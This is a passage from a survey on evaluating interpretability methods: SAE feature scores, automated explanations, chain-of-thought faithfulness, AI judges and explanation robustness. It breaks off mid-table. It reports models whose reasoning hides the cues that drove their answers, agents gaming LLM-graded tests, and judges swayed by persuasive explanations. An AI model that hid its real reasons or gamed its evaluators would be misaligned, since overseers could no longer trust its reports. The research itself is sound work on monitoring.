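
### Matching features to human labels

For images, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) based their scores on existing human labels in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. The labels came from CUB, a set of bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes such as "striped breast", and COCO, a set of everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of objects. They trained SAEs of four designs, with 128 to 4,096 features, on the summary vectors that CLIP and DINOv2 produce for each picture.

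They treat a feature as simply on or off and compare it with a label using the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision $P$ is the share of the feature's pictures that have the attribute, and recall $R$ is the share of all pictures with the attribute that are among the feature's pictures.

SAEs often split a concept among several features, so a single feature can match the concept poorly even when the dictionary contains all of it. Suppose 100 pictures show a striped breast. Feature A is on for 60 of them, and feature B is on for 30 of the other 40, plus 10 pictures without stripes.

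| | Correct | Wrong | Missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| B | 30 | 10 | 70 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| A or B | 90 | 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Klotz and colleagues build such groups one feature at a time. They pick the best single feature, remove the pictures it found from the target, and then pick the feature that best matches the rest. Here the procedure picks A first. B's F1 against the 40 remaining pictures is 0.75, so the procedure picks B next, even though it looked weak at the start. The search stops after three features, or earlier if adding another doesn't raise the group's F1.

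Features are chosen with more weight on precision than on recall, because later features can add pictures that the first one missed but can't remove its false alarms. Groups of features chosen this way consistently matched the labels better than single features did.

Larger dictionaries get better label matches by chance alone. An untrained sparse autoencoder's score rose steadily as its dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 features, so Klotz and colleagues subtract that score when they compare dictionaries of different sizes.

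### Changing one attribute at a time

A feature can match a label without representing what the label names. For one feature matched to "sports ball", the four pictures that activated it most were all tennis scenes, and one of them showed no ball. To catch such cases, Klotz and colleagues used the image editor Flux2 to make pairs of pictures that differ in a single attribute. They made 2,933 pairs that change one attribute of a bird, such as its breast from solid to striped (synCUB), and 2,534 pairs that remove one kind of object from a scene (synCOCO).

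For each pair, they check whether the group matched to the added attribute switches on and the group matched to the removed one switches off. A group counts as on if any of its features is active. The score, called TAPAScore (for targeted attribute perturbation alignment), is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the share of pairs in which the group switches on minus the share in which it switches off. Suppose that in 100 pairs the "striped" group switches on 60 times and off 10 times, while the "solid" group switches off 40 times and on 10 times. Then $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.5, $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.3, and the score is 0.8. The maximum is 2 for synCUB, but only 1 for synCOCO, where nothing is added.

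People rejected 36% of the synCOCO pairs that an automatic classifier had approved, mostly because part of the object was still there. People checked every pair kept in synCOCO. In synCUB, they mainly checked pairs the classifier had flagged, and a blind review suggests that about one in ten of the unflagged pairs is faulty.

Klotz and colleagues then tested which scores could distinguish trained SAEs from an untrained one and from random activations. Only TAPAScore and their matching scores did so reliably. The matching scores fell clearly and TAPAScore dropped to almost zero, while the monosemanticity score hardly changed. Another score, based on a predictor trained to relate features to labelled attributes, failed on CUB but not on COCO. A score that measures whether similar pictures stay close together after encoding was higher for the untrained SAE.

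The comparison is a little unfair to the monosemanticity score, which was designed for individual features, because Klotz and colleagues averaged it over whole dictionaries. An untrained SAE is also a weaker baseline than the partly random SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues used. In their study, a similar method of matching single features to labels gave trained SAEs only a small advantage over these. Testing the partly random SAEs on synCUB and synCOCO would show how much the new scores can detect.

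The two new scores did not always agree. When TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active, were trained on CLIP's vectors for CUB, matching improved up to 2,048 features, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO with CLIP, matching levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 features. TAPAScore then declined in three of the four designs, although in one of them only at the largest size. In the fourth, the Matryoshka SAE, TAPAScore peaked at 2,048 features but was lower overall. With DINOv2 the declines were milder, and on CUB the Matryoshka SAE responded best at the largest sizes.

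Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but this may not apply beyond their experiments because the CUB collection is small. For two of the designs, reconstruction of unseen CUB pictures got worse as the dictionary grew, a sign that the SAEs had too little data for their size. A lack of data can't explain the decline on COCO, where reconstruction kept improving. But even the largest of these dictionaries has only one-fortieth as many features as the transcoder for a single layer of Gemma 3.

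TAPAScore has weaknesses too. It counts a feature that drops from strongly to barely active as unchanged. Klotz and colleagues defend this by arguing that a feature whose strength distinguishes several concepts hasn't separated them properly. The matched groups also changed state for unedited attributes in about 12% of cases in synCOCO and 21% in synCUB. Klotz and colleagues call this drift low, but 21% seems considerable for edits meant to change only one attribute.

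Both scores also depend on the labels. For "orange upperparts", three of the four pictures with the highest activations showed birds that were orange underneath, so the features had apparently learned the colour but not its location. Neither score credits a dictionary for containing a visual concept that nobody labelled.

### An automated score for pictures

Automated scores need no labels. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted one such score from text to images. They divide each picture into a 4-by-4 grid, and a vision-language model, LLaVA 1.5, captions every square. A Gemma language model then proposes a concept for a feature from the captions and the feature's activations on five pictures. It uses this concept to predict the feature's activations on ten other pictures, five of which strongly activate the feature. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

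They tested 27 configurations, made up of three SAE designs, three image encoders (DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP) and three collections of pictures. Each dictionary had 12,288 features, and they scored about 200 of them. The last two columns below are averages over the nine configurations of each design:

| SAE design | Features active per patch | $R^2$ | Monosemanticity score | Automated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
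| ReLU | about 6,100 | 0.93–0.99 | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| TopK | about 2,400 | 0.90–0.99 | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | at most 100 | 0.89–0.99 | 0.006 | 0.35 |

The matching pursuit SAE adds one feature at a time, each chosen to fit what the previous ones left unexplained.

Reconstruction was good in all 27 configurations, but none had an automated score above 0.44. The correlation between the monosemanticity and automated scores was about −0.33, so configurations that scored higher on one tended to score lower on the other. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single score of this kind is enough to verify that a vision SAE is interpretable.

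Part of the disagreement probably comes from the monosemanticity formula, which penalises rare features. As we would expect, the sparsest design had the lowest monosemanticity score for every encoder and collection, and the densest had the highest. DINOv2's raw activations, which are not sparse, also had higher monosemanticity scores than the SAE features but lower automated scores. Comparisons between encoders are also doubtful, because Chiaburu and colleagues measured picture similarity with a different encoder in each case.

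Many of these dictionaries were also weak. The ReLU SAEs used about half of their features, roughly 6,100, on every patch to describe a vector of at most 768 numbers. The TopK SAEs used about 2,400. With so many active features, good reconstruction is easy and is little evidence that the SAE has separated any concepts. By comparison, the transcoders for Gemma 3 have 48 active features out of 163,840.

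The ReLU dictionaries may have learned almost no directions. Chiaburu and colleagues report the highest similarity between any two directions in each dictionary. It was 0.3146 for DINOv2 and 0.2111 for both ViT and SigLIP, regardless of which of the three image collections was used. Training on different data should have produced different values. Random directions in spaces of these widths would give about 0.29 for DINOv2 and 0.21 for the other two, so the directions probably stayed very close to a shared random starting point. If so, these dictionaries' average automated scores of 0.26 support Korznikov and colleagues' point that features can seem interpretable without learned directions.

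These objections don't apply to the matching pursuit SAEs, which were properly sparse. Their automated scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.43, but it is unclear how much of the shortfall is due to the captions. A caption of one square loses visual detail, and most of the resulting explanations used generic terms. If the grid cuts a beak in half, the captions of both squares may omit it. Shuffling the captions reduced the score to about zero, so they do carry relevant information, but a low score could still mean that the caption left out what the feature detects.

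Chiaburu and colleagues tested whether the automated score reflects human judgment by having people do the same task. Across 14 pictures, the scores of people and the AI model correlated at 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The study had 16 usable participants and covered two features, which stood for branches and water, both easy to name. It gives some support for the method on simple concepts and almost none on difficult ones.

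### Concepts that may not be single directions

All these scores treat a feature as a candidate for one concept, which follows from the linear representation hypothesis. Chiaburu and colleagues argue that training an SAE enforces only the mathematical part of the hypothesis, that each activation is a sum of a few nearly perpendicular directions. It is an extra assumption that people can understand those directions.

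Low SAE scores don't refute the hypothesis that activations are made up of linear features, because an SAE can miss features that exist. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%. Two SAEs trained on the same data can also learn different features.

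A deeper objection is that some concepts may vary continuously. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that many concepts lie on manifolds, which are curved surfaces or lines in activation space. They show that an SAE can capture a manifold either with a small group of features that together span the whole shape or with many features that each cover a small part of it.

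If the encoder represents the direction a bird is facing as a circle, an SAE could use four features pointing up, down, left and right on that circle. Most birds would then activate two of them, and only the combination would reveal the angle. A researcher who labels features one by one would misread both. Alternatively, the SAE could use twelve features that each cover 30 degrees. Each would have a clear meaning, but the dictionary would not show that the twelve belong together.

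The second case could also explain why larger dictionaries sometimes score worse. Suppose people label a quarter of the circle "facing left". One 30-degree feature detects a third of these pictures, for an F1 of 0.5, and three together detect them all, for an F1 of 1. If the dictionary doubles in size and each feature covers only 15 degrees, it describes the angle more precisely, but the best group of three detects only half the pictures and its F1 falls to 0.67. Editing a picture to turn a bird to the left would then often activate a feature outside the group, so TAPAScore would fall too.

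Korznikov and colleagues consider a related defence of SAEs, that groups of features might be meaningful even when single features aren't. They reply that researchers label and steer features individually, so having to rely on groups would undermine the main uses of SAEs. They also found that the best partly random SAEs came within 3% to 8% of trained ones when a classifier could use five features. But that test uses yes-or-no concepts, so it may miss the advantage of a group of features that together represent an angle.

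### From image encoders to generators

Klotz et al. and Chiaburu et al. both tested image encoders, which don't generate text or images. SigLIP, CLIP and DINOv2 can all supply the visual input of a vision-language model, so the results are relevant to that component. The results don't cover the language model that writes the answer or the denoising network of a diffusion model.

Scores disagree in similar ways in studies of generators. Xu and colleagues found dictionaries with near-perfect reconstruction but few features to search. Yeung and colleagues' SAE was worse than the alternative at reconstruction but better at timing. Their prompt-switching test resembles TAPAScore because the researchers choose the change themselves.

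Researchers could apply TAPAScore to a vision-language model by running both pictures of a synCUB pair through it. They would have to count a feature as present if it is active on *any* visual token, because information about the bird's breast may have moved away from the image patches that show it. With 163,840 features per layer, some would match almost any label by chance, so subtracting the score of an untrained dictionary would matter more than it does for encoders.

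A diffusion model that takes only text has no input picture to edit. Researchers could instead use Surkov and colleagues' pairs of pictures, which were generated from the same noise with slightly different prompts, and check at every denoising step whether the matched features differ between the two runs. They would have to discard pairs in which the generator ignored the prompt change, because a feature that stayed off would then be correct.

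## Can explanations written or graded by AI models be trusted?

The automated interpretability score is one of several methods that rely on AI models to produce or check explanations. Researchers use AI models in three ways: to explain their own answers, to describe what happens inside another model, and to grade explanations.

Written reasoning and automatic descriptions take far less work than tracing a circuit by hand, but they soon become too numerous for people to check, so researchers use models to check them as well. Automated description has tended to work worst on large models, where it is needed most. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* summarises early experiments on text models in which the descriptions' scores fell sharply as the model being explained grew.

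### Planting a cue

Many vision-language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this text is faithful, researchers can plant a cue that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) used 100 questions about which of two objects in a picture is closer to the camera. Each question had two versions, one with a cue pointing to the right answer and one with a cue pointing to the wrong answer. Some cues were in the text, such as a hint or asterisks around one option, and others were in the picture, such as a hint printed on the image or a thicker box around one object. For the questions that a model got right with the helpful cue and wrong with the misleading one, GPT-4.1 sorted the model's reasoning by whether it relied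 on the cue, mentioned it but dismissed it, or left it out.

Only models trained to reason with reinforcement learning, such as Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, named the cue as a reason with any frequency. Ordinary models and those that had learned to reason from worked examples hardly ever did, however strongly the cue affected their answers. Even the models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned cues in pictures less often than cues in text, and they almost never mentioned the thickness of a box or whether an object was on the left or right.

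Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models leave out reasons that would sound unreasonable. Results on two sets of photographs fit this idea. The models' reasoning often cited the background when they had to tell water birds from land birds. No model's reasoning gave gender as a reason for deciding whether a celebrity had blond hair, although many mentioned it.

Sometimes the reasoning supports the right answer and then abruptly switches to the one the cue points to. Such a switch could be a warning sign when the reasoning doesn't mention the cue, but it was less common with cues in pictures.

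### Mentioning a cue and following it anyway

A model that mentions every cue may still follow them all. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, therefore measured both behaviours on the same scenes. They call it a silent failure when a model follows a misleading cue without mentioning it:

$$\text{silent failure rate} = \text{rate of following} \times (1 - \text{share of those answers that mention the cue})$$

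The rate can fall because the model follows fewer cues or because it mentions more of them.

The main comparison used 50 scenes in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B had correctly named the colour of a polygon. When marks in the picture indicated a wrong colour, the model gave that colour in 44 scenes, and 40 of those failures were silent. When a written hint indicated the same wrong colour as the marks, the model gave it in 49 scenes, but only six failures were silent. Anyone tracking only silent failures would see an improvement from 80% of scenes to 12%, although the model was wrong more often. In those 49 failures, the reasoning mostly mentioned the written hint, and it left out the marks in 41.

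Rahimiakbar and colleagues singled out this comparison after the fact, so it is best read as a counterexample. On photographs with recoloured objects, adding the hint raised both errors and silent failures in all four models tested. Asking for visual evidence and a mention of any cues didn't reliably help either. Errors rose in seven of 12 comparisons, stayed the same in two and fell in three.

Newer commercial models varied just as much. On one set of questions, GPT-6 Luna followed the misleading cues in 19 of 22 cases and never mentioned them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them in 20 of 42 polygon scenes and mentioned them every time. When a model doesn't mention a mark in the picture, these tests can't show whether it overlooked the mark or registered it without reporting it.

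### Does the written reasoning do any work?

Rahimiakbar and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning text affects the answer. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues and started its response with reasoning it had written earlier. The model chose the right answer three times when the cues had influenced that reasoning, and 30 times when it had written the reasoning for the same photographs without cues.

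Stating only the model's earlier answer worked even better than including its reasoning, with 38 right. When the researchers removed the answer from the reasoning, the model was right only once. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from the answer contained in the text, which would weaken the evidence that the reasoning matters. However, the editing left mostly generic remarks, so a detailed description of the picture might have done better.

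Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, asked whether one model's reasoning leads other models to the same answer. They used five text-only models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and first had another model delete any explicit statement of the answer from the reasoning. Shared reasoning raised the rate at which models agreed from 25% to 66% on 100 medical calculations, and from 54% to 62% on tasks that required working out a rule from examples.

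The models also converged on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B solved 45% of the medical problems without any reasoning, but only 24% when it received the reasoning of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. When Pal and colleagues trained another small model on these problems with reinforcement learning, agreement among the models that received its reasoning rose from 11% to 39%, while their accuracy stayed at about 30%. Reasoning that leads other models to the same answer isn't necessarily correct, and the test doesn't measure whether it is faithful to the model that wrote it.

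People's ratings of explanations may follow agreement between models more closely than accuracy. This was the case when fifteen computer science and healthcare researchers rated explanations from four set-ups, but four set-ups are too few to establish a trend.

Self-explanations can still be valuable, as *Pando* found for models that had learned to explain themselves truthfully. But it is hard to know whether a given model has learned to do this.

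### Agents that experiment on features

A second model that describes a feature usually sees only a fixed set of examples. If they all show children in bow ties, it can't determine whether the feature responds to the child or the tie. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, an agent that can run experiments to find out. It uses GPT-4V, a vision-language model, to write short programs that can retrieve the 15 photographs that activate a neuron most, generate new pictures, edit existing ones and measure how the neuron responds. In the bow tie example, MAIA could generate a dog in a bow tie and a child without one, then revise its hypothesis based on the results.

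To evaluate MAIA's descriptions, Rott Shaham and colleagues had GPT-4 turn them into prompts for pictures that should or shouldn't activate the neuron, then generated the pictures and measured the activations. In three image models, MAIA's descriptions predicted the activations better than those of MILAN, an earlier system that labels the top examples in one pass. MAIA's descriptions were often as good as those by human experts using the same tools. This test is attractive because the result depends on the neuron's response rather than on whether a grader finds the description convincing.

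MAIA was also tested on artificial neurons built from an object detector, for which the correct descriptions were known. Its descriptions again predicted activations about as well as people's did. But the agent still needed human steering, because it tended to seek confirmation of its hypotheses and draw conclusions from too few images.

Researchers have continued to use this design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapts MAIA's tools, and *AnyBottle* (2026) gives a MAIA agent 25 rounds to label a visual concept. Researchers have also applied automated naming to models that generate text from images. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Hyland, 2025) uses it on features of the radiology model MAIRA-2 and identifies concepts such as pacemakers and an enlarged heart.

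It is less clear that running experiments improves the descriptions. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the components of six published circuits in text-only models. The agent made about 14 tool calls per component, and GPT-5 compared its explanations with the published ones. The agent did about as well as the same model working in one pass from a fixed set of results.

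The published explanations were an unreliable standard. One attention head labeled "previous-token head" attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time across 150 passages. Claude could also list the heads of the best-known circuit and their functions without running any experiment.

To test whether the agent used its evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed the real results with randomly shuffled ones:

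$$(1-\alpha)\cdot \text{real result} + \alpha\cdot \text{shuffled result}$$

Accuracy dropped substantially when $\alpha$ rose above 0.7, so memory alone can't explain the agent's performance. Accuracy hardly dropped at lower values, either because memory filled the gaps or because the real pattern was still recognisable.

They also propose a test that needs neither published answers nor a judge. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. A grouping of heads gets a positive score if heads behave more like those in their own group than like those in other groups. Expert groupings scored 0.02 to 0.21 across five tasks, the agent's averaged −0.13 to 0.07, and random ones averaged −0.28 to −0.18. But the test checks only the grouping, so a system could sort every head correctly and still describe each group wrongly.

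### How a plausible explanation misleads a judge

In many evaluations, an AI model decides whether an answer is right. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an explanation can sway that decision when the judge can check the answer against a picture. The 14 judges were six commercial models from the Gemini and GPT families and eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen and InternVL families.

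The main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to cause hallucinations. GPT-5.4 mini supplied one answer to each, of which 96 were wrong and 84 correct. The judge saw the picture, the question and the answer, but no reference answer, and chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The answer stayed the same while the explanation varied:

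- A plain explanation justifies the answer after the fact.
- A chain of thought is the reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini wrote along with the answer.
- A persuasive explanation uses one of 41 techniques, such as flattery, threats or appeals to experts.
- A vacuous explanation is generic text that would fit any question.
- A mismatched explanation belongs to a different question from the same domain.

Cai and colleagues report two rates:

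$$\text{CRR} = \Pr(\text{reject} \mid \text{answer wrong}), \qquad \text{IRR} = \Pr(\text{reject} \mid \text{answer correct})$$

A good judge has a high correct rejection rate (CRR) and a low incorrect rejection rate (IRR). The table gives averages over the 14 judges. The last column shows the share of all verdicts that were right, which can be calculated from the two rates.

| Explanation | CRR | IRR | Right verdicts |
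|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | 58% |
| Plain | 29.7% | 12.6% | 57% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | 56% |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% | 57% |
| Vacuous | 45.5% | 25.1% | 59% |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% | 61% |

Ordinary explanations misled the judges as much as deliberately persuasive ones. Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" after seeing a plausible explanation, compared with 10% after seeing a vacuous one. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem because, with explanations, judges also accepted more of the correct answers.

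Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to tell right from wrong, $d'$, from its strictness, $c$:

$$d' = z(\text{CRR}) - z(\text{IRR}), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[z(\text{CRR}) + z(\text{IRR})\bigr]$$

where $z$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. With the average rates in the table, a plain explanation changes $d'$ only from 0.54 to 0.61, but lowers $c$ from −0.46 to −0.84. Calculated judge by judge, the average change in $d'$ was indistinguishable from zero. The explanations made judges more lenient without making them clearly better at finding errors.

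Cai and colleagues repeated the test on 11 judges with blank images:

| Explanation | CRR, real image | CRR, blank image | IRR, real image | IRR, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 59.9% | 25.9% | 54.3% |
| Plain | 25.7% | 37.1% | 12.8% | 29.6% |
| Chain of thought | 25.0% | 34.4% | 11.0% | 26.0% |
| Persuasive (written with access to the image) | 25.6% | 35.8% | 12.1% | 28.1% |

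The gap between the two rates is larger with real images, so the judges do use the images. But with a plain explanation, they accepted 63% of wrong answers about a missing image. The judges differed greatly, with Qwen3-VL-32B rejecting 83% of these answers and Gemma 3 27B only 12%.

The judges' inability to answer the questions themselves can't explain the whole effect. On 70 easy questions, they answered 93% correctly on their own, yet persuasive explanations lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. With explanations, two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected slightly more wrong answers on the main set but slightly fewer in a separate test on everyday scenes.

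The same test also gives reason for caution about showing attribution maps to an AI judge. Twelve judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers when no explanation was given and 57.5% when the answers came with a plain explanation. They rejected only 50.3% when a red box also marked the object that the wrong answer named. The box showed where the object was, but gave no evidence that the object was the right answer.

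Changing the judges' instructions helped only a little. When ten judges saw persuasive explanations, their CRR was 24.4%. It rose to 30.4% when they were asked to be cautious, and to 27.5% when they were instead asked to work out their own answer first. Without explanations, their CRR was 40.2%.

### When an AI grader is good enough

These shifts can distort a benchmark. Suppose two models each answer half the questions correctly, but only one explains its answers. At the average rates above, the judges would accept 79% of the explained answers and 67% of the unexplained ones, a 12-point advantage with no difference in accuracy. The simplest remedy is to grade answers without their explanations. Where that is impossible, a benchmark should at least report the two rejection rates separately.

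Interpretability researchers often can't remove the explanation, because it is what they want to grade. AI graders are most trustworthy when everything they need is in the text. Rahimiakbar and colleagues used an AI grader to decide whether a model's reasoning mentioned a cue, and it agreed with the final human labels in 54 of 55 cases for visual cues and 58 of 58 for written ones. The two human labelers had agreed with each other in 86% and 91% of cases, respectively, before they resolved their differences.

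Judging pictures is harder. In *DifFRACT*, for example, an AI judge still classified many plain sticks as baseball bats. But Cai and colleagues didn't have people judge the same answers, so the explanations might mislead human graders too.

Another argument for AI graders is their low cost, which lets researchers score every explanation instead of a small sample. But it also lets agents optimise against the score. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes agents that develop interpretable models for other agents to read, using tests graded by language models. The scores correlated strongly with performance on later tasks, but some agents found ways to game the tests. It is also unclear how well the scores reflect what people can understand.

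Researchers can detect a grader that ignores the evidence by shuffling the experimental results, as Haklay and colleagues did, replacing the picture with a blank one, or attaching an explanation to the wrong item. A grader that passes such a test can still be unreliable. All 14 of the judges Cai and colleagues tested became stricter when the explanation belonged to another question, but 12 of them became more lenient when it was plausible. A stricter control for descriptions of features would be to have a model write a convincing but false description of each feature and count how often the grader accepts it.

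## Do explanations stay the same when they should?

Researchers can test an explanation's robustness without a grader or ground truth by checking whether the explanation changes when, and only when, the model's computation changes.

A common measure of the first half is local stability:

$$S(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le r} \frac{\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|}{\|x'-x\|}$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the explanation for the input $x$, and $x'$ is any input within a small distance $r$ of $x$. If a picture changes by 0.1 and its attribution map by 0.5, the ratio is 5, and lower is better. A method that highlights the centre of every picture gets the best possible score, 0, although its maps contain no information about the model.

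The second half needs its own test. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore look for two kinds of failure:

$$\max_{x':\; d_x(x,x')\le\epsilon} d_z(x,x') \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{x':\; d_x(x,x')\ge\delta} d_z(x,x')$$

where $d_x$ is the distance between two inputs and $d_z$ the distance between their explanations. The first quantity should be small, because similar inputs should get similar explanations. The second should be large. A constant explanation scores 0 on both, so it passes the first test and fails the second.

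Both measures use the change in the input as a stand-in for the change in the computation, but a small change to a picture can make a model rely on different evidence. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, cite a test that avoids this problem. It adds a constant to the whole image and adjusts the first layer's bias to cancel it, so the later layers' computation stays the same. For example, if a model computes $2x + b$ with $x = 3$ and $b = 0$, raising $x$ to 4 and lowering $b$ to −2 leaves the output at 6. The gradient is 2 in both cases, but the gradient multiplied by the input, another popular score, rises from 6 to 8 even though the shift has no effect on the output.

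### Small changes to a picture or a sentence

Faint noise in an image can substantially change which pixels rank highest in an attribution map. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, added faint random noise to 512 photographs that a classifier had labelled correctly. For all three attribution methods they tested, the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels before and after adding noise overlapped by less than 30% on average. But the overall shape of the maps hardly changed, so much of the difference was probably pixels with similar scores changing places.

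Deliberately chosen changes altered explanations more. In a photograph of a trailer truck, such a change moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck without changing the label. Dombrowski and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog so that its attribution map matched that of a cat. They tested six methods on 100 photographs each, and the classifier's output typically changed by only about 0.001.

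They trace this sensitivity to the shape of the function the network computes. All the images that produce the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it, just as the steepest way up a hill is perpendicular to a contour line. On a circular contour with a radius of 100 metres, walking 10 metres turns the uphill direction by about 6 degrees. With a radius of 10 metres, it turns by 57 degrees. The theorem for networks has the same form:

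$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p,p_0)$$

where $h$ is the gradient scaled to length one, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature nearby, and $d$ is the distance between the two images along the surface. A linear model has flat surfaces, so its gradient is the same for every image.

The theorem suggests fixing this by computing the map from a copy of the network with the sharp corner of each ReLU rounded off. With enough rounding, the original maps reappeared and became much harder to manipulate. But a smoothed map describes the copy, so it could gain some of its stability by being less faithful to the original network.

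Ghorbani and colleagues add that both maps may be correct. A gradient measures how a tiny change to an input would affect the network's output, and this effect can differ between two nearly identical pictures. In that case the network is fragile, and the maps accurately reflect this. A doctor who wants to know why a scan looks malignant would still have little use for the map.

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on SAE features in three text models. They had GPT-4.1-mini replace one word of a short text with a synonym, then compared the sets of most active features before and after the change. Only 66% to 73% of the features stayed in the set. A single token chosen to cause the most disruption reduced the overlap to between 20% and 30%.

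To find out whether the models themselves had changed, the researchers trained probes to detect broad properties, such as whether a prompt was harmful. After the disruptive changes, the probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before. They conclude that the SAE representation is fragile even when the model is stable.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a probe for one broad property can't detect other changes in the activations, and a new word should activate some new features. The overlap score also gives a barely active feature the same weight as a strongly active one. Li and colleagues followed individual features chosen for their very high or very low activations, and found that no synonym switched any of them on or off. Disruptive tokens, however, switched off about 90% of selected features. A fairer test would compare the change in the features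 with the change in the activations.

Comparable tests of multimodal generators are scarce. For image encoders, Klotz and colleagues used edited pictures of birds and scenes to test both halves of the definition, since features for the edited attribute should respond and the others should not. Qin and colleagues ran a more basic test on models that match pictures with text or answer questions about pictures. They repeated each explanation with the same input and model and calculated the rank correlation between runs, so any disagreement comes only from random sampling in the explanation method.

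### Two seeds, two dictionaries

An SAE's training starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed. If the features belong to the model, two seeds should lead to the same dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) tests this on text models. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with different seeds and 32,768 features each on activations from the small model Pythia 160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order.

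The features come in no particular order, so the researchers must first pair them. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. Suppose feature A1 has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with B1 and 0.80 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.20 with B2. Pairing A1 with its closest match, B1, leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.10. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.65, so the algorithm returns that matching.

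Paulo and Belrose ran the matching twice, once on the direction each feature reads (the encoder) and once on the direction it writes (the decoder). They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both. Matched directions could therefore be up to about 46 degrees apart, yet only 42% of the features qualified. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the share was 30%.

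More training data increases the overlap between SAEs' features, but slowly. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. By the same definition of shared, one common SAE design shared 2.2% of its features with the reference after 5 million tokens and 28.9% after 50 million. Its reconstruction was already close to the reference's by then, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that another run would find the same features.

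Even these figures may overstate how consistent the features are. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the feature has the same position in both dictionaries, which is very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random weights.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of features appeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% appeared in at most 5%. The share of these unstable features fell with more training, but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

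The design of the SAE also affects how stable its features are. In an older design that penalizes total activation, only 0.3% of features were unstable, but the SAE explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the TopK design at similar sparsity.

### Anchoring features to real data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found the same instability in image encoders and proposed a remedy. Their measure is the average cosine similarity after the best matching:

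$$\text{Stability}(D,D') = \max_{\Pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\bigl(d_i,\, d'_{\Pi(i)}\bigr)$$

where $\Pi$ pairs the $n$ features of one dictionary with those of the other. For TopK SAEs on DINOv2, the result was 0.54. Fel and colleagues read this, as a first approximation, to mean that half the concepts survive a change of seed. But the average would be the same if every feature had turned by 57 degrees.

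An ordinary SAE can place its features anywhere in activation space. An archetypal SAE has to build each one as a weighted average of real activations, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. Using every activation would be infeasible, so they summarise the data as 32,000 cluster centres. A relaxed version also allows a small deviation:

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

where $C$ holds the cluster centres, $W$ the weights and $\Lambda$ the deviations, whose size has a fixed limit. The table compares the relaxed version with a standard TopK SAE on DINOv2.

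| | TopK SAE | Relaxed archetypal SAE |
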